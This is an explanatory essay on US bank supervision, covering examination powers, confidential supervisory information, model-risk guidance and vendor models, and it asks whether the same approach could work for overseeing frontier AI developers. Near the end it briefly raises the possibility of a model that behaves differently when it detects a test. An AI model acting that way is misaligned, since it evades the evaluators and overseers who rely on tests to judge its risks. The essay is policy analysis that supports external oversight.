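# Confidential bank supervision as a model for overseeing frontier AI

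## How bank supervision exchanges secrecy for access

Bank supervision is the continuing official scrutiny of individual banks. In the United States, government examiners may look at almost anything inside a bank, including its accounts, board papers, computer systems, and the staff who run them. The law keeps most of what they find secret, even from the bank's shareholders. This arrangement has recently attracted interest from people who want outside scrutiny of frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

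### Rules and the people who check

Even specialists confuse supervision with regulation. Regulators write the rules, which cover who may own a bank, what a bank may do, and the minimum requirements it must meet (Eisenbach, Hirtle and colleagues, *Supervising Large Complex Financial Institutions*, 2016). Supervisors check whether a particular bank follows those rules and whether it runs its business prudently where no rule applies. For example, a rule might set how much capital (the owners' money that absorbs losses) a bank must hold, while a supervisor checks whether the managers understand the loans whose losses could use up that capital. The bank remains responsible for managing its risks, and the supervisor mostly assesses how well it does so.

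Three federal agencies do most bank supervision in the United States, alongside state banking departments. The Federal Reserve ("the Fed"), the central bank, supervises the holding companies that own banks, the state-chartered banks that have joined the Federal Reserve System, and the US operations of foreign banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), part of the Treasury, supervises national banks and federal savings associations. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits and supervises state-chartered banks outside the Federal Reserve System. A large banking group often has more than one of these supervisors, with the Fed supervising the parent company and the OCC supervising the bank it owns.

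US banks vary widely in size. According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision and Regulation Report* (2026), the eight largest and most complex US banking groups held $16.7 trillion in assets at the end of 2025. The 3,316 community banking organizations under the Fed's supervision held a combined $3.1 trillion.

### The teams at the largest banks

Supervisors examine small banks periodically, assessing each bank's condition at one date, but they supervise the largest banks year-round. The fullest public account of this year-round supervision is *Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues, 2017), written by staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York from interviews with colleagues and internal data. The data end in 2014, so the figures are out of date, and the Fed has reorganized since.

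Each of the largest firms had its own supervisory team of 8 to 21 people, 12 on average, plus a group of specialists in areas such as credit, liquidity or model risk. A senior officer led the team and dealt with the bank's chief executive and board. Financial analysts met the chief financial officer, and other team members monitored the bank's main lines of business.

The team could ask for any report or data the firm produced. It also had access to the firm's internal reporting systems and received daily, weekly and monthly reports, far more than it could study in detail, so members looked mainly for changes. In meetings they asked managers questions such as "How did you get comfortable with that decision?" They often asked several people the same question, because inconsistent answers can point to a problem. Most of the work was routine like this. Of the 189 staff (counted by hours worked)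 whom the New York Fed devoted to its largest firms in 2014, only 25 were on formal examinations of a single firm.

Working this closely with a bank can compromise supervisors' independence, so the Fed limited team members to five years at most with the same team. Team leaders stayed about 2.3 years on average. Teams had traditionally spent about 90 percent of their hours in offices inside the bank. By 2014 that share had dropped to about 55 percent, and the New York Fed was moving the teams back to its own building, partly to keep their judgment independent.

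### One examination from start to finish

Suppose such a team doubts a bank's estimate of how much cash it would need in a week of heavy withdrawals. This example is invented, but the Fed did examine banks' assumptions about deposits in late 2025. The team adds the topic to its plan for the year, which the bank does not see. The public sees a general list of priorities and some of the examiners' handbooks. Several of these handbooks became public only recently. The Fed published the first of its staff manuals for the largest banks in December 2025, and the OCC first released its internal manual on supervisory findings in August 2026, according to Jones Day's *Final OCC/FDIC Rule Provides Greater Transparency and Consistency* (2026).

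The examination begins with a letter that announces it and requests documents. The team writes a memo setting out its questions and the tests it will run. It then meets with the bank's staff, checks individual transactions where needed, and writes internal memos that more senior supervisors review. At a close-out meeting, the examiners tell the bank what they found, and a written report follows. *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Guynn and Williams, 2026), issued as instructions to Fed staff in April 2026, added that the report may not differ materially from what the bank heard at that meeting. Outsiders see none of this because the letter, the answers and the report are all confidential supervisory information (CSI), the legal name for material that banks and officials may not freely disclose.

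If the examiners conclude that the bank's estimate is badly wrong, they issue a supervisory finding, usually called a "matter requiring attention". The Fed calls the urgent ones "matters requiring immediate attention". In the finding, the examiners identify the weakness and require the bank to fix it.

The threshold for issuing a matter requiring attention has just risen. Under a rule that took effect on November 2, 2026, summarized in the OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), OCC and FDIC examiners need either an actual violation of banking law or an imprudent practice. The practice must have materially harmed the bank's finances, or be one that could reasonably be expected to do so or to put the deposit insurance fund at material risk of loss. For anything less, examiners may offer a "supervisory observation", which the bank is free to ignore. The Fed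 did not join the rule but adopted comparable standards through guidance, as Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026) notes. Examiners can therefore still issue a finding over a withdrawal estimate that could cause the bank to fail, but if the estimate is only poorly documented, they can probably offer no more than an observation.

Critics of the rule objected that sloppy procedures can be an early sign of financial trouble. The agencies replied in the Federal Register (2026) that this did not match their supervisory experience. They may be right, but most of that experience is recorded in confidential examination records, so the critics have no way to check it.

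The Federal Reserve publishes totals for its open findings, but not how many each bank has or what they concern. At the end of 2025, the eight largest banking groups had a combined 121 open findings, and the 16 next-largest US groups had 162. In February 2026, the Fed began reviewing every open finding related to safety and soundness, to close or downgrade those that no longer met its standard.

Follow-up is slow. The bank writes a plan, carries it out and reports back, and the supervisors decide whether to close the finding. Ordinary findings that the New York Fed issued to its largest firms from January 2011 and had closed by November 2014 took an average of 1.4 years to close. Supervisors at the time wanted to know whether a repair would last. Under the April 2026 instructions, they were to stop testing for that, close a finding as soon as the bank had fixed the fault, and rely on the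 bank's internal auditors to confirm the fix unless those auditors were deficient. If the repair later failed, examiners could issue a new finding. The Federal Reserve's *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026) has since been reissued in an edition dated September 24.

The Fed's inspector general reviewed a set of findings from examinations that covered several large banks at once. The Federal Reserve OIG's *The Board's and Reserve Banks' Practices for Following Up* (2026) reports that, for most of these findings, staff took several months to finish checking the repairs after the banks submitted their evidence. Relying on a bank's own auditors should shorten the wait, but it requires trusting the bank more. Outsiders can read the inspector general's overall conclusions but cannot follow any one bank's progress.

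The examination also helps determine the bank's supervisory rating. The best-known scale is CAMELS, which runs from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) and covers capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. The Fed uses a separate scheme for large holding companies, which covers capital, liquidity, and governance and controls. A poor rating can stop a bank from merging or opening branches. Ratings are secret, and few people even inside the bank know them. The public learns only what share of banks is in satisfactory condition.

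A bank that fails to fix a serious weakness may face an enforcement order, and supervisors can issue one immediately if the problem is bad enough. Some measures stronger than an ordinary finding stay private, notably the memorandum of understanding, an agreement that often restricts what the bank may do until it fixes the problem. A formal cease-and-desist order is legally binding, and the agency can fine a bank that disobeys it. In extreme cases, the FDIC can end a bank's deposit insurance. Agencies normally publish these formal orders, which are often how outsiders first learn that an examination went badly.

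Few cases lead to formal action. Eisenbach and colleagues counted about 1,500 findings at the largest firms supervised by the New York Fed between January 2011 and November 2014, along with some 20 confidential agreements and some 20 formal actions. Only the formal actions, a little over 1 percent of the total, were generally public. That share understates their importance, since one order can cover far more serious problems than a typical finding, but someone who read only the published orders would still have missed nearly everything supervisors asked these banks to change.

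### The bargain

The bank gives the supervisor access to its books, systems and staff. In return, the supervisor keeps what it saw and concluded confidential, unless the problems are serious enough for a formal order. The bank must also keep the supervisor's conclusions confidential, so it may not advertise a good rating or publish a finding in order to dispute it.

Banks never negotiated this exchange and cannot refuse an examination. But the law cannot compel them to be frank, and the usual first argument for secrecy is that it encourages them to be. Supervision depends on conversation. One court, quoted in Brookings' *The curse of confidential supervisory information*, called it an "iterative process of comment by the regulators and response by the bank" and stressed that much of it is informal. A manager who expects her doubts to appear in the newspaper will stop voicing them to examiners,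 who will then get little beyond the documents they request.

Secrecy is also supposed to prevent deposit runs. A bank lends out most of its deposits for years at a time but promises to repay depositors on demand. It cannot repay everyone at once without selling assets quickly, probably at a loss. Depositors who expect others to withdraw therefore have a reason to withdraw first, and if enough of them do, they can bring down a bank that would otherwise have survived. Deposit insurance removes this motive for most households, but not for companies with balances far above the insured limit. In March 2023, withdrawals of uninsured deposits helped bring down several large banks whose finances were already weak, including Silicon Valley Bank. The fear is that publishing a rating of 4 would cause the failure the examiners were trying to prevent. *Modernizing Supervisory Information Sharing*, by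 Seifert, a lawyer who once worked at the FDIC, includes depositor confidence among its reasons for confidentiality, along with candor and the need to keep sensitive findings from moving markets.

Supervisors also rely heavily on banks' confidential information, as New York Fed economists point out on the blog Liberty Street Economics. Supervisors study how a bank makes its money, what it plans to do next and where it is exposed, all of which its competitors would want to know.

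There are two old concerns about this arrangement. One is regulatory capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the firms it oversees instead of the public. This can happen without bribery, since an examiner may hope for a job at the bank or, after years of meetings with its managers, come to see the world as they do. The five-year limit on team membership exists partly for this reason. Secrecy makes capture harder to detect because the public cannot see when an examiner has softened a finding or never written it.

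The other worry is that the public cannot judge the supervisor. Peter Conti-Brown, who wrote the Brookings essay, has spent years on a history of bank supervision and found agency lawyers unwilling to release some records more than a century old. He argues that public accountability is almost entirely missing from the system. Investors cannot learn that supervisors think a bank is in trouble, and a well-run bank cannot prove that supervisors think well of it. Secrecy can hide harsh supervision as well as lenient supervision, because a bank that believes its examiner is being unreasonable cannot make its case in public. The agencies recognize the tension. When the OCC (2026) proposed new disclosure rules in August, it weighed the exchange of information with banks against the transparency needed to hold the agency accountable.

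AI developers now present a similar problem. They hold much of the best evidence about the risks of their models, including test results and records of models that nobody outside the company can use, and they say that publishing all of it would help rivals and attackers. The worry about attackers is plausible. In April 2026 Anthropic held back its Mythos model from broad release because it might expose unknown security flaws, and the heads of the Treasury and the Fed called in the chiefs of the largest banks to discuss the danger, according to Semafor's *Fed, Treasury summon Wall Street chiefs over AI fears* (2026). Later that year Anthropic let evaluators from METR, an independent group that tests AI models, work inside the company, and its chief executive compared the arrangement to bank supervision. Such an arrangement is attractive because someone other than the developer could read all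 the evidence without making it public.

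## How examiners see a bank's own models and its vendors' models

Banks use models to decide who gets a loan and to estimate how much cash they would need in a bad week. Examiners may inspect these models under the examination statutes, the oldest of which predates the agencies' guidance on model risk by almost 150 years. Model risk is the risk of loss or bad decisions from a model that is wrong or misused. People often mistake the guidance, known for fifteen years by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7, for the source of the right of access. In it, the agencies described the evidence a bank should have ready when examiners ask.

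### The power to examine

For national banks, the power goes back to the National Bank Act of 1864. The U.S. Code's *Appointment of examiners; examination of member banks, State banks, and trust companies* now lets OCC examiners make "a thorough examination of all the affairs of the bank" and question its officers and agents under oath. They may also examine the bank's affiliates, meaning companies tied to it by ownership or control, as far as needed to understand the bank's dealings with them. If an affiliate refuses, the bank faces a penalty of up to $5,000 a day and can lose its rights as a national bank. Almost everything examiners write is secret, but the Comptroller, who heads the OCC, may publish a bank's examination report, after giving 90 days' notice, if the bank has not followed the agency's recommendations within 120 days.

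FDIC examiners work under a separate section, 12 U.S.C. 1820. They may examine banks including insured state banks outside the Federal Reserve System and any bank that applies for deposit insurance, according to the U.S. Code's *Banks and Banking*. Justia's *2021 US Code* (2021) has the same phrase, "thorough examination". Other provisions cover the banks and holding companies that the Fed supervises.

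Section 481 applies to a bank's models even though Congress wrote it for ledgers and vaults and did not mention models. A loan-pricing model is as much a part of a bank's affairs as its ledger is, so an examiner can ask for the model's code, the data its developers used and the minutes of the meeting where the bank approved it, and can interview the developers. The bank cannot refuse by claiming that the model is a trade secret.

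Time limits examiners much more than legal power does. One of the largest banks may run hundreds of models, and its supervisory team can rebuild very few of them. Examiners usually choose some models, read what the bank's own checkers wrote about them, and ask how the bank responded. This works only if banks have competent checkers who document their work, and the agencies issued the model guidance largely to ensure that they do.

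### What the 2011 guidance asked banks to keep

The Fed and the OCC wrote SR 11-7 together and issued it in April 2011. The FDIC adopted it with technical changes in June 2017, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). The agencies defined a model broadly, as any quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories and assumptions to turn input data into numerical estimates. This included methods whose inputs came from expert judgment, as long as the output was numerical.

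The central idea was "effective challenge," which meant that people who did not build a model should criticize it and the bank should listen to them. The critics needed a reason to be honest, enough skill to find the faults, and enough standing to get them fixed. A junior analyst who reports to the model's developer may well spot an error, but she lacks the standing to stop the model from being used.

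Most of that challenge took place in validation, the checks by people independent of the developers that a model works as intended. Validation had three parts:

- **Conceptual soundness.** The validators asked whether the design made sense. They looked at why the developers chose these variables, where the data came from, what the model assumed, and how its output moved when an input changed.
- **Ongoing monitoring.** Once the model was in use, the bank checked that the data still arrived correctly and that nobody had altered the code without approval. It also checked that its customers and markets still resembled those the developers had in mind, and it compared the output with that of other models.
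- **Outcomes analysis.** The bank compared the model's predictions with what happened. In a back-test, it did this for a period that the developers had not used to build the model.

The agencies also asked for an inventory of every model in use, in development or recently retired, and for documentation good enough that someone new to a model could understand how it worked and where it was likely to fail. Examiners rely on the inventory to choose which models to look at, and on the documentation to trace what the bank did about a model's problems. If the validators flagged a weakness in March and the model was still running unchanged in December, an examiner can ask who decided to leave it.

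SR 11-7 was guidance and not legally binding, but banks had reason to treat it as a set of rules because the agencies that wrote it also rated them. In 2025 the OCC had to tell community banks that the guidance did not require them to validate every model each year.

### What changed in April 2026

On April 17, 2026, the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with a shorter text, which the Fed numbered SR 26-2 and the OCC issued as Bulletin 2026-13. The main parts of the old scheme survived, as the consulting firm Patomak points out in *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. These include effective challenge and the three parts of validation. The agencies changed which banks and models the guidance covers and what happens if a bank ignores it.

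The old guidance had no size threshold when the Fed and the OCC issued it. The agencies expect the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, but it may also be relevant to a smaller bank that relies on many complex models or has moved into business that a community bank would not normally do.

The definition of a model is now narrower too. It covers only "complex" quantitative methods based on statistical, economic or financial theories and leaves out simple spreadsheet arithmetic and software that merely follows fixed rules.

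How much effort a bank puts into overseeing a model now depends on the model's "materiality", which combines exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much business depends on the model's output, for instance the size of the loan portfolio it affects. Purpose matters because a model that a bank uses to meet a regulatory requirement or manage its financial risks is generally more important than one it uses for something else. For a model it considers immaterial, a bank may do little more than list it, monitor its performance, and notice if it becomes material. For a material model, the agencies still expect rigorous checks, normally before first use. The bank classifies its own models, and an examiner can dispute a classification only if she notices it.

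The largest change concerns enforcement. The agencies now state that they will not criticize a bank for departing from the guidance, although they note in a footnote that they may still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe or unsound practice. A higher threshold for supervisory findings also took effect at the OCC and the FDIC in November 2026. Under the two changes together, their examiners can no longer issue a "matter requiring attention" for a missing validation report if there is no violation of law or prospect of material harm.

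There is a decent case for this. Banks can spend a great deal of effort documenting models that could never hurt them, and Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, wants examiners to concentrate on what makes banks fail. A less obvious drawback is that examiners relied on the paperwork to supervise far more models than they could inspect themselves. They have the same legal power as before, but they will get less information by using it if banks respond to the new text by writing less down. It is too early to know whether banks will do that.

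### Generative AI is outside the guidance but not outside examination

The new guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and agentic AI, which takes actions with some independence. The agencies left them out because they consider both "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers other machine-learning models, such as one that scores card payments for fraud.

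In a speech ten days later, *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* (Bowman, 2026), the vice chair explained that supervisors had stretched the old guidance beyond its original purpose and that new technologies might need a different approach. For now, the agencies expect banks to rely on their other risk-management practices. An opinion article in American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, complained that this leaves bankers to work out many of the problems themselves.

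There is also a technical reason to hesitate, because the three-part scheme fits large language models badly. A validator can ask why a credit model includes income, but no developer can explain why any one of a language model's billions of parameters has its value. Outcomes analysis compares a prediction with a later fact, and for a drafted letter or a summary of a loan file there is often neither. The OCC acknowledged some of this in a spring 2026 report, which Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) quotes on the lack of explainability and on validation methods that are still evolving. The OCC also expected that banks might use such systems more in material financial decisions.

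When they issued the new guidance, the agencies promised to publish a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management in general and banks' use of AI in particular, including generative and agentic systems. Such a request imposes no rules; it gathers views before the agencies decide whether to act, as The Daily Record (2026) noted in June. In July, the consulting firm CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned. The agencies do not appear to have issued it by early December 2026, so its questions are unknown. A separate request, which five agencies made in 2021 and the CFPB's *Agencies Seek Wide Range of Views* announced, covered uses of AI such as fraud prevention and credit underwriting.

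Examiners have not waited for guidance on generative AI models before questioning banks about AI, and the examination statutes do not require them to. By June, regulators were asking banks about AI in writing and in conversation but had not yet prescribed anything, according to The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. In October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported that the Fed and two other US regulators were questioning banks about advanced models. Its sources said the regulators had asked whether banks use Chinese-developed technology, whether they use AI agents in cyber defense, and whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems.

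On November 4 the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for these conversations about AI, which the agency calls "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's new name for it. The framework has sixteen components, including testing and vendor risk. Its main idea is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow, however sophisticated the technology is. The OCC gives the example of a simple rule-following agent that can initiate payments, which may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents.

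An examiner using the framework might ask what a system is for, what data it can reach, what actions it can take and who can suspend it. She might also ask whether a person approves each action beforehand or only watches and can step in. The principles of model risk management "may be instructive" here, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), but a bank may adapt them for systems that give different answers to the same question or that a vendor updates continuously.

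The framework imposes no formal requirements on banks. The OCC does not even expect them to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). A sensible bank will still read it to learn what examiners may ask. State examiners, whose agencies supervise about 79 percent of US banks, have something similar. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reported in September that the state regulators' umbrella group had published questions, documents and risk tiers that its members may use.

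### Models that a bank buys

The models discussed so far belong to the bank, and the examiner can ask to see all of them. Many banks instead license models from vendors, the outside companies that build them, and often never see the code. Vendors withhold it for commercial reasons and because they worry that borrowers who knew the formula could game it, much as the Fed long worried that banks would game its stress-test models.

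In the 2026 guidance, the agencies accept that a bank may not get a vendor's code, data or full method, but they do not excuse it from validating the model. They consider it sound practice for the bank to understand the model's design, the reasoning behind it, the data its developers used and how well it performs. The bank should then monitor the model and compare its output with real outcomes. It can do this checking itself or hire someone. If the vendor has customized the model, the bank should also document and justify the adjustments.

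The guidance contains no list of papers that a bank must obtain, and it is not binding in any case. In practice a bank needs roughly the following from the vendor:

- a description of the method and the variables
- an account of the borrowers and years in the development data
- the vendor's own test results
- a statement of where the model should not be used
- notice before the vendor changes anything

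Under the 2011 guidance, the agencies expected vendors to supply test results and state their products' limitations, and banks to plan for losing a vendor. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell describes the 2026 expectations as "streamlined". They may be reduced further, because Bowman considers the agencies' guidance on outside suppliers vague and has said they are simplifying it too.

A bank without access to a vendor model's code can still learn a good deal about it by feeding it invented applicants to see how the score changes, and by comparing its predictions with the bank's own loan records. If the vendor won't describe the development data, the bank can limit what it uses the model for or choose another vendor. Large banks can write their demands into the contract, which small banks often can't do. Small banks tend to receive AI in updates from the company that runs their main account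 software, often with little explanation of how it works, according to State of AI, an online reference work. The OCC asked about small banks' relationships with these companies in its *Request for Information Regarding Community Banks' Engagement with Core Service Providers*, on which comments closed in January 2026.

Where a contract is not enough, the agencies can use a power that banks lack. The Bank Service Company Act lets them examine certain work that a bank hires another company to do (12 U.S.C. 1867(c)). As PolicyRisk's *Banks and Banking* reproduces the provision, the agency may regulate and examine the work "to the same extent" as if the bank were doing it on its own premises. The bank must notify its supervisor of the arrangement within 30 days, a requirement that dates to 1978, according to the notes in the U.S. Code. An examiner who cannot find the code at the bank can therefore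 request it from the vendor.

This power is strong, but it covers only the performance of the service, which is narrower than the "affairs" of the whole company, so a vendor's work for retailers is not obviously within the bank examiner's authority. It also applies only to the kinds of services that the Act authorizes. These are broad. One section includes bookkeeping and "statistical" functions, and another, which OpenJurist's *12 USC 1864* reproduces, allows services other than deposit-taking that the Fed has approved by regulation. A vendor might still argue that it performs no service because it sells software for the bank to run. That argument is stronger when the program runs on the bank's computers than when it runs on the vendor's.

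Unlike bank supervisors, the National Credit Union Administration (NCUA), which supervises credit unions (deposit-taking cooperatives owned by their members), has no legal authority to examine their vendors. Congress temporarily gave it that authority to deal with the year-2000 computer problem and let it expire at the end of 2001. State of AI, summarizing a May 2025 report by Congress's audit agency, adds that the NCUA's guidance on model risk covers only models of interest rate risk. If a bank and a credit union license the same scoring model, the bank's supervisor can ask the vendor how it works, while the NCUA has to rely on the credit union, which may not know, or on the vendor's voluntary cooperation.

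### A licensed credit score, from four positions

Suppose a bank with $60 billion in assets licenses a model to screen applicants for personal loans. The model estimates each applicant's chance of defaulting within a year. It is a conventional statistical model, so the 2026 guidance applies. The bank uses it to make 20,000 loans of $12,000 each, or $240 million in all. These numbers are invented.

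The vendor keeps the code private but gives the bank a description of the variables, a summary of the two million past borrowers whose records it used, and its own test results. The bank's validators read these and then test the model on an imaginary applicant. They double her debts, leave everything else unchanged, and approve the model after seeing her predicted chance of default rise.

A year later they carry out the outcomes test. They group the loans by predicted default rate and count how many borrowers defaulted.

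| Predicted default rate | Loans | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults | Actual default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8,000 | 80 | 82 | 1.0% |
| 3% | 6,000 | 180 | 192 | 3.2% |
| 6% | 4,000 | 240 | 308 | 7.7% |
| 10% | 2,000 | 200 | 318 | 15.9% |
| All loans: 3.5% | 20,000 | 700 | 900 | 4.5% |

The model still ranks the groups correctly, since each group defaulted more often than the one above it in the table. Its predicted default rates are accurate for safe borrowers but much too low for risky ones. Chance does not explain the error. In the riskiest group, defaults exceeded the prediction by 118, while the standard deviation would be only √(2,000 × 0.10 × 0.90), or about 13, if borrowers defaulted independently of one another.

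However, borrowers do not default independently. Many get into trouble together when unemployment rises, so the vendor model's error may partly reflect a bad year. To check, the validators build a simple model from the bank's own older loans and apply it to the same borrowers. Suppose it predicts a 15 percent default rate for the riskiest group. Neither model used data from the year being predicted, so the more likely explanation is that the two million borrowers in the vendor's data differed from this bank's customers. The bank can then raise its estimates for the riskier groups, lend to fewer people in them, or ask the vendor to refit the model.

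Even full access to the code would not let examiners tell from this test whether the model wrongly turned away people who would have repaid. The bank knows what happened only to applicants it accepted, so the people it rejected do not appear in the table.

The people with a stake in this model see very different parts of it:

| | Vendor | Bank's validators | Examiner | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
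| Code and exact formula | Yes | No, unless the contract provides for it | Not at the bank; may ask the vendor under the Act | No |
| Development data | Yes | A summary | The same summary; may ask the vendor for more | No |
| Results of this bank's loans | Only if the bank shares them | Yes | Yes | Broad totals in the bank's accounts |
| Validation report | Only what the bank passes on | Yes | Yes | No |
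| Examiner's conclusions | Normally no | Those the bank needs them to act on | Yes | No, unless a public order follows |

US law entitles a rejected applicant to the main reasons for the refusal. She therefore learns a little more than the rest of the public, but not whether the model has a known fault.

Suppose the examiner discovers that the bank never ran the outcomes test. Until April 2026, an OCC examiner had both the general guidance and a 1997 bulletin on examining credit-scoring models, and she would probably have written a finding. The OCC has withdrawn both, and she cannot criticize the bank merely for departing from the new guidance. If each default costs the bank $8,000, the 200 defaults that the model failed to predict cost $1.6 million, which is trivial for a bank of this size. Unless she finds a violation of law, such as unlawful discrimination, she can probably offer only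 an observation. The missing test could support a finding if the bank used the same score for $20 billion of lending.

"Full access" fairly describes examiners' legal position towards a bank's own models, but in practice they look closely only at what they have time to select. For a licensed model, they start with what the vendor chose to give the bank and have to go to the vendor, under a narrower power, to see the rest.

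### Could examiners reach an AI developer this way?

Suppose a bank pays a frontier AI developer to run a language model that summarizes loan files for the bank's staff. The developer now does on its own computers what bank employees used to do. This is much like the clerical and data-processing work that the Bank Service Company Act was written for, so the agencies could probably examine it. It is less clear whether they could examine much more than how the developer runs the service.

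The agencies could argue that the words "to the same extent" cover the language model's training. If the bank had built the model itself, examiners could have asked how its staff trained and tested it, and they should not lose that power because the bank bought the model instead. The developer could answer that it trained the model for all its customers and performs only the summarizing for this bank. The subsection's wording somewhat supports the developer, since Congress let examiners review the performance of the service and did not mention the provider's other affairs, whereas it wrote "all the affairs" in the statute on national banks.

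On either reading, bank examiners could not examine a model that the developer has not sold to any bank. That excludes the systems developers use only internally, which may be their most capable. The examination would also have a narrow purpose, which is to find out whether a service could harm the bank or its customers, for example by leaking account data or failing on a busy day. An examiner would have no particular reason to ask whether the same model could help someone attack a power grid, or whether it behaves differently when it detects a test.

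Many banks also get AI indirectly, from a software company that pays the developer. The agencies would then have to argue that the developer, too, is performing a service for the bank. In October, Anand and colleagues reported that US regulators were questioning the banks, not the companies that make the models. No examination of a frontier AI developer under the Act appears to be on the public record, although one would normally be confidential.

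## Who may reveal a supervisory finding, and the 2026 proposals to change that

Under the rules that the OCC (2026) proposed in August, a company that the agency can examine under the Bank Service Company Act would be a "supervised entity", like a bank. If bank examiners examined an AI developer that serves a bank, the developer would therefore need permission to reveal examination material, including the examiners' conclusions, unless an exception applied.

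No single law governs this secrecy. Examiners, banks, people who request government records and people who sue banks all come under different rules.

### What the secrecy covers

Each agency has its own regulations on confidential supervisory information (CSI) in title 12 of the Code of Federal Regulations (part 261 for the Fed, part 4 for the OCC and part 309 for the FDIC). The OCC's current rules have only a broad category of "non-public OCC information", and the agency proposes to define CSI as a subset of it. CSI would be any record that the OCC may withhold under one of two exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the law under which anyone can request federal records. Exemption 8 covers bank examination records. Exemption 5 covers privileged government documents, in this case those under the bank examination privilege. The OCC's examples of CSI include examination reports,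 supervisory letters, investigation files and examiners' sworn testimony about their work.

The FDIC's June proposal, *Disclosure of Information* (2026), defines "confidential information" to include anything derived from an exempt record. Under this definition, a bank treasurer's slide summarizing an examination report is as confidential as the report.

Both proposals exclude a bank's own business records from CSI while the bank holds them. The OCC gives the example of a business plan. The secrecy rules do not stop the bank from showing its own copy to anyone, but a copy it gives examiners for an examination is CSI. The distinction is harder to apply to a memo in which the bank's staff discuss how to fix a weakness that examiners found. Simpson Thacher's *FDIC and OCC Propose New Frameworks for Disclosure of Confidential Supervisory Information* (2026), a memo to the law firm's clients,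 expresses doubt that the new wording settles such cases.

### Officials

Two criminal statutes apply to officials. Under 18 U.S.C. 1906, an examiner who reveals a borrower's name or the collateral for a loan without permission can go to prison for up to a year. Under the Trade Secrets Act, 18 U.S.C. 1905, a federal employee who without legal authority reveals a company's trade secrets, or certain other business information such as its profits and losses, can also go to prison for up to a year and loses her job.

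In his Brookings essay, Peter Conti-Brown writes that Congress has made it a crime for examiners to disclose CSI. His description is broader than the text of section 1906, which does not mention ratings or findings, although an examination report will often contain something that one statute or the other protects. The agencies' regulations cover what the statutes do not. For example, current and former OCC staff may not disclose any non-public OCC information without authorization. If someone subpoenas them for it, they must notify the agency's lawyers and, if they have to appear, "respectfully decline" to produce it.

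### Banks, and the claim that the government owns the information

A bank generally needs its supervisor's approval before it shows CSI to an outsider. The FDIC's current rule is the strictest. It lets a bank share CSI without approval only with its own directors, officers and employees and, in some cases, its parent company, so the bank formally needs permission to show an examination report to the outside lawyer it hired to help it respond. Other bank regulators have long made exceptions for outside lawyers and auditors, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDIC Proposes Substantial Overhaul of Confidential Information Regulations* (2026).

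The agencies have backed these rules by claiming that CSI is government property even when a bank holds it. As Conti-Brown explains, the Fed goes further and argues that anyone who discloses CSI without permission may violate 18 U.S.C. 641, the statute against stealing public money, property or records. He finds this theory much less credible than the other grounds for secrecy because it can apply to documents that a bank wrote and wants to release.

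Recent court decisions have weakened the theory. In *United States v. Blaszczak* (2022), a federal appeals court overturned theft and fraud convictions of people who leaked or traded on a Medicare agency's plans to cut payments. The Justice Department had conceded that confidential government information typically counts as property only if it has economic value to the agency that holds it. An examiner's opinion of a bank is useful to the government as a regulator, but the government does not sell it.

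The OCC cites this case in proposing to narrow its claim. It would claim ownership of the information it holds, but would claim copies held by others only to the extent that its rules restrict passing them on. It would also delete references to section 641 from its regulations, bulletins and examination reports. Section 641 itself would not change. The OCC could still refer a case to the Justice Department, though it expects to do so only in extraordinary circumstances, and it would keep its civil enforcement powers. Those powers probably matter more to a bank than the remote chance of prosecution, because the agency that could use them also sets the bank's rating.

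The OCC's proposed text would also forbid anyone who obtains the information without authorization from copying it or disclosing it further. Read literally, this applies to a journalist who receives a leaked examination report. The First Amendment would probably protect her if she published the report, but it would not protect the bank employee who sent it to her.

### People who request records

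An agency can refuse a FOIA request for an examination report under Exemption 8, which covers anything "contained in or related to" examination, operating or condition reports that an agency responsible for supervising financial institutions writes or uses. Courts have read "related to" broadly. In a 2014 case against the OCC, a federal court found that the phrase covers any document with a logical connection to such a report. The OCC notes that courts have justified the exemption mainly by the danger of bank runs and secondarily by supervisors' need for banks' cooperation.

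Exemption 8 permits an agency to withhold a record but does not require it to. Under the OCC's proposed rule, the agency would withhold a record only if another law forbids its release or the agency can reasonably foresee harm to an interest that the exemption protects. The OCC could also release exempt records at its discretion. The agencies could therefore lift much of the secrecy without an act of Congress, except where a statute such as the Trade Secrets Act applies.

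### People who sue a bank

Someone suing a bank can ask a court to order the release of examination records, and the agency can respond by claiming the bank examination privilege. Judges developed this privilege and limited it to examiners' opinions and recommendations and the bank's replies to them, so it does not cover facts. If an examination report records that a bank has lent $400 million to one property company and that the examiners consider this reckless, the privilege covers the examiners' opinion but not the amount lent.

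A judge can override the privilege for good cause. The judge considers how relevant the material is, whether the same evidence is available elsewhere, how serious the lawsuit is, what part the government plays in it, and whether release would make officials more timid in future.

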